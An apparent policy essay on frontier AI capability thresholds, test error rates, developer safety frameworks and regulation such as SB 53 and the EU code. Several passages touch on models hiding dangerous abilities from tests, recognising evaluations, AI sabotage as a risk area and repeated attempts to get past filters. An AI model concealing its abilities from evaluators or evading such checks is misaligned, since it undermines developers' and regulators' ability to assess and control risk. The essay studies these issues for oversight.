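Expected value is most useful for GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose the model would have done 100 million tasks a week and harmed an outsider in one of every 100,000. That makes 1,000 incidents a week, enough for luck to average out, as it does with road deaths. OpenAI could have estimated the rate from its tests and its staff's use of the model, then compared the harm with what users would gain over their existing models. If the incidents were like those it had just disclosed, the calculation would probably have favoured holding the model back. If the rate was instead one in a billion, there would have been an incident about every ten weeks, and both expected value and hypothetical retrospection might have permitted the release. Outsiders would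 need the model's actual incident rate to check OpenAI's decision, and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra's rate to check whether OpenAI has been consistent.

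## Setting and applying capability thresholds

Outsiders who can't see a developer's test results have trouble telling whether the developer held two models to the same standard. A capability threshold helps because the developer sets it in advance. Because the threshold is a standing policy, the developer may have to defend each use of it as well as the decision to adopt it.

A reasonable rule can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a policy requires strong safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a biology test. A model scores 48, and a tester points out that it solved the hardest problems and lost marks only for layout. If the developer released it without strong safeguards and someone was harmed with its help, "We followed our policy" would be a poor defense to offer that person, since the policy allowed the developer to do more.

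Exceptions that drop safeguards deserve more suspicion than exceptions that add them. If a model scores above the threshold a week before its launch, somebody will probably find a reason to discount the test. The reason may be good, but the developer set the threshold early to keep launch pressure from influencing the decision. It would be sensible to let staff add safeguards on their own judgement but require an outsider's agreement before they drop any.

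### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as current. That version took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind introduced version 3.1 of its policy on 17 April. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was working on a replacement in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 thresholds on 1 September.

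| Developer | Version | Areas with thresholds | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Narrower definition of automated research |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Persuasion moved to other policies |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | An earlier warning level, stronger security against misuse |

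Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can design a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented pathways. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capability, beyond a general requirement for sufficient safeguards.

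This gap became important when OpenAI developed Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had it. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring increased its computing needs by about 20 per cent. OpenAI was therefore strengthening its safeguards and rewriting its framework while already developing the model that needed them. Leaving the response open was defensible in April 2025 if Critical models seemed far off, but it became harder to defend as each new model came closer to that threshold.

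Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a lower level for models that fall just short of the main threshold. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, a model at the lower level gets its own assessment and proportionate safeguards. A small difference near the main threshold, such as between 48 and 52, therefore matters less. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

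### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has met a threshold. A model meets this one if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if a normal year made training nine times as effective, a year at double the rate would make it 81 times as effective.

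On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not met if the overall rate of progress is steady or falling, even if AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it considers a steady trend evidence against that.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version of the report that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they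 had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had crossed it.

Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer could not defend doing nothing at 1.97. It could start some safeguards at 1.5 and the rest at 2. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

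Zinner reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. Relying on expectations is wise because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time that progress shows up in test scores. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic has not published enough of its evidence for them to try.

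Changing the definition of a capability threshold as a model approaches it looks suspicious, even when the new definition is better. The developer can address this suspicion by reporting the result under both definitions. If the model is below both thresholds, the change made no difference. If it is above only the old one, everybody can see that the change put the model below the threshold and that the developer has to defend it.

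### When the test is wrong

Most capability tests are less subtle than this one, but they still make mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model could significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its test catches 90 per cent of models that have the ability and wrongly flags 20 per cent of those that don't. These are the results it should expect for 1,000 such models:

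| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 90 | 10 |
| Lacks the ability | 180 | 720 |
| Share that has the ability | 33% | 1.4% |

A flagged model therefore has a 1-in-3 chance of being dangerous (90 ÷ 270), so it is still more likely to be harmless. A model that passes has about a 1-in-73 chance of being dangerous (10 ÷ 730).

The developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards, release it with strong ones, or withhold it. The strong safeguards are filters on biology questions, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and better protection against theft of the weights.

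*The test flags a harmless model.* If the developer releases the model with strong safeguards, it refuses a microbiology student's ordinary questions for a year. The developer can tell her that there was a one-in-three chance of the model helping someone make a weapon, and that she could have applied for an exemption. This is a good answer if the exemption was available in practice. Withholding the model is harder to defend, because accountants and translators can't use it either, and filters might have been enough.

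The filters would have to be reliable, though. If a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer therefore needs to notice repeated attempts and close the account. If it can't do that, or if one successful answer would be enough to make the weapon, a one-in-three chance may still justify withholding the model.

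*The test passes a dangerous model.* The developer releases it with only ordinary safeguards, and an attacker gets the help he needs. The developer can't defend the release just by saying that the model passed, because it knew that the test misses one dangerous model in ten. Whether the developer has a better defence depends on how much strong safeguards would have interfered with legitimate use. If the filter would have refused one legitimate question in 10,000, the victims' families could fairly ask why a 1-in-73 chance that the model was dangerous wasn't enough reason to switch the filter on. If the filter would have made the model useless in hospital laboratories, the developer could point to the patients who benefited from leaving it off.

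A second test might help. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that passes both has about a 0.17 per cent chance of being dangerous. But a model that hides its ability from one test will probably hide it from another. If half of the ten dangerous models that passed the first test would pass any test, the chance after a second pass is still nearly 1 per cent. The developer should therefore choose a second test that could fail for different reasons, such as retraining the model to bring out the ability instead of asking it more questions.

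The developer must also defend the policy behind these decisions. The next table compares four policies over 1,000 models, assuming the two tests' mistakes are independent.

| Strong safeguards | Dangerous models without them | Harmless models with them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 |
| After a flag | 10 | 180 |
| Unless the model passes two tests | 1 | 324 |
| Always | 0 | 900 |

Before any testing, each model has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and passing the first test. Over ten releases, the chance of this happening at least once is nearly 10 per cent. If strong safeguards impose little burden, the developer should probably use them on every model of this type, or at least on every model that has not passed two quite different tests.

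### Two precautionary decisions from 2025

Two developers faced doubtful evidence of this kind in 2025, and both chose the stronger safeguards.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of filters and security measures aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could use its ordinary safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from its capability thresholds. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent and those who also had Opus 4 about 63 per cent, according to Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models.

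If Opus 4 was harmless, researchers whose legitimate questions the filters blocked have the strongest complaint. Anthropic can answer that the filters covered a narrow range of topics and that the trial gave grounds for concern. If it was dangerous and somebody got past the filters, the victims could ask why Anthropic launched it. Anthropic could cite the more than 3,000 hours outsiders spent attacking a prototype of the filters without finding a method that worked on everything. It would also have to admit that a few people beat a later version in a public challenge that February. Both answers seem good enough to make the launch defensible, provided Anthropic was ready to repair the filters quickly.

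Anthropic's change to the rule on 14 May, eight days before the launch, is harder to defend. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that they were more likely to get one by defeating the filters than by theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. But if even one employee stole the weights and published them, large numbers of people would have an unguarded model, and nobody could recall it. Anthropic may have had good reason to think such a theft very unlikely, but it would be in a stronger position if it had made the change months earlier, when nobody could suspect that the launch date had influenced it.

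OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution. In February, it had written that its models were "on the cusp" of this ability. The safeguards included training the model to refuse, automatic monitoring of conversations and action against offending accounts.

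The decision is easy to defend to users who lost little. A virologist who could not use the agent for vaccine research has a more serious complaint, and OpenAI's answer to her depends on whether it offered verified researchers another way to get access. OpenAI could tell the victims of an attack that it had acted on the warning instead of waiting for proof.

The two companies made similar decisions under different rules. Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was far from the threshold, so doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI seems to have done more than its definition literally required. That was to its credit, but a rule that depends on such goodwill could fail under a tighter deadline. A better rule would specify in advance how much doubt is enough to trigger safeguards.

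### Clauses about rivals

Both companies' frameworks also address what to do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

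Anthropic makes no general promise to meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, but it promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving a highly capable model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protection is at least as good.

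The two clauses lead to different decisions when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. Suppose each company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that it is well ahead. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place because nobody has confirmed that a rival has released anything. Anthropic's clause imposes no duty to delay, because a 70 per cent chance is not clear evidence. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but victims could not hold it to that.

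OpenAI's clause is therefore easier to defend in theory. Its weakness is that it relies on a developer's judgement that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Several developers may each relax their filters slightly in response to the same careless rival, and these changes could together increase the risk meaningfully. The clause would be safer if each developer had to include in its risk estimate the relaxations that others were likely to make after seeing its own.

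When Anthropic relies on the argument that others would cause the danger anyway, its risk report must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of going ahead and list what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. The report must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions help people who later judge the decision, because the company has to write down what it believes about its rivals at the time.

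GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. This is right, because a company that breaks a promise wrongs the people who relied on it, and it can avoid that by not making the promise. But someone injured with the model's help also has a complaint about the injury, and the company cannot remove that complaint by warning everybody beforehand that it might go ahead.

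### Choosing not to test

Hansson judges a decision by what the decision-maker was justified in believing, so a developer might seem able to improve its position by learning less. Suppose the developer in the example uses strong safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 20 per cent. If it never runs the test, the chance stays at 10 per cent and it can use ordinary safeguards. If it runs the test, there is a 27 per cent chance of a flag, which would mean a lot of extra work.

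A developer that chooses not to test a model has to defend that choice too. After an attack, it would have to tell the victims' families that it knew of a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models and decided not to run it. If the test would have taken only a week, that decision would be very hard to defend. Nor could the developer plead ignorance about the model, because it chose not to find out.

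The developer's duty to justify what it did not do has a limit. If it must defend not running a test, it must also defend not looking for better tests, and not hiring people who might have looked, but each further omission is harder to complain about. The families have a strong complaint about an obvious test that would have taken a week, a weaker one about a two-year research project, and almost none about a technique that nobody had reason to think of. The developer can stop searching when the gain it could reasonably expect would no longer justify the time and money.

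The reply also allows for cases in which testing is a bad idea. The retraining OpenAI used on gpt-oss, for example, produces a more dangerous model, which somebody could steal. A developer could defend skipping such a test, but only if it then assumed that the model had the ability being tested for.

This suggests treating an untested model as if the test had flagged it. Doing so reverses the incentive, because the developer in the example starts with strong safeguards and has a 73 per cent chance of escaping them by testing. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

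The new rule rewards bad tests. Suppose the developer uses a cheaper test that catches only half of dangerous models and still flags 20 per cent of harmless ones. A model that passes has a 6.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, almost five times as high as before, yet the developer can announce that it passed. A test that passes everything would leave the chance at 10 per cent. The rule should therefore be based on the chance of danger that remains after testing, and the developer should say how often its test misses the ability. The developer rarely has many models known to be dangerous, so it will usually have to estimate this figure, for example by measuring how often its testers find an ability that another team has hidden in a model.

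No such rule solves the problem that a developer that tests thoroughly produces documents for critics to quote, while one that tests little produces almost none. According to its policy page, Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. A company with no such policy had no lapses to report. Someone who follows Hansson's method honestly will not treat a lack of reported lapses as evidence of safety, because she has to answer for the tests she left out. An outsider may make that mistake, and needs some way to find out which tests were never run.

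### What the record should contain

A fair later judgement depends on records written before the outcome. For a threshold decision, the developer should keep at least:

- the options it considered, including those it rejected early
- its estimate of the danger before the tests, with a date
- the tests it ran, how hard it tried to bring out the ability, and how often it thinks they fail
- the tests it chose not to run, and the reasons
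- any staff or outside testers who disagreed, in their own words
- what it believed about rivals at the time
- the safeguards it chose and what would have made it choose others

Anthropic's August report records some of the branches the company had considered. Its section on misaligned AI lists limitations, such as the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or recognise tests more often. Anthropic's policy also requires it to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people.

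The same policy contains something close to hypothetical retrospection. When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss whether the decision appears reasonable given important information that has emerged since. Under Hansson's standard, such information counts against the original decision only if the company should have had it at the time.

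Outsiders often cannot see the record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which redactions mattered to them. A developer could go further without revealing secrets by publishing a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code calculated from its text, on the day of the decision. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but a court or regulator that later obtains the record can use it to check that nobody has changed the text.

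California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires part of this. It applies in full to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

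SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception is close to Hansson's standard, since a developer can be wrong without breaking the law if it had good grounds for what it said. But the law sets no level of acceptable risk, and a developer that skips a test breaches the law only if its framework promised that test.

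The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and decide beforehand which levels are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. They must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and usually have outsiders evaluate the model.

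The code requires signatories to keep their documentation for at least ten years after release, twice as long as California requires for redacted material. The longer period suits decisions about publishing weights, because the consequences may take years to appear. The code also covers the reasons for key decisions, which a later judge will most want to read.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

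Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies an acceptable probability of disaster. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss limits that would, such as a rule that a model must not raise the probability of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They think such limits are more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about harm. But estimates of the risk are too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions, so they recommend that companies use numerical limits to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

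In the testing example, suppose the limit is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose also that experts estimate the chance at 1 in 500 per year if the model has the ability and only ordinary safeguards.

| Test result | Chance of the ability | Yearly chance of an attack | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.4% | 0.27 in 10,000 | Yes |
| No test | 10% | 2 in 10,000 | No |
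| Flag | 33% | 6.7 in 10,000 | No |

The developer may use ordinary safeguards if the model passes the test, but needs safeguards that prevent at least 85 per cent of the attacks if the model is flagged. This rule is much more informative than one that only calls for strong safeguards, and it also determines what to do with an untested model.

But if the experts are wrong by a factor of ten and the chance of an attack is 1 in 50, the figure after a pass rises to 2.7 in 10,000 and the developer unknowingly exceeds the limit. An error this large would not be surprising for an event that has never happened. Aviation regulators can require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but they have failure records that AI developers lack.

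Later proposals try to keep the numerical limit on risk while making it easier to apply. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, recommends that developers state how much risk they will tolerate and translate it into pairs of test scores. If a model reaches the first score, on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach the second, on a test of their own. The developer can then check the scores instead of estimating the chance of an attack for every model. Setting the pairs still involves guesswork, but the developer does it only once, and outsiders can examine it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Deepika Raman and colleagues, adds that limits should leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates.

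Like any fixed cut-off for risk, a numerical limit does not reflect how much people gain from a model or who gains. A developer could still use the limit as a ceiling, which would rule out some excuses for taking a risk, and then approve a risk below it only if that risk was defensible.

The limit would also have to cover more than one company. If ten developers each kept to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and their risks were independent, the public would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits. The combined risk is a good reason to agree, because no single developer can decide how much risk they may all impose together, and each would find its own share easy to defend.
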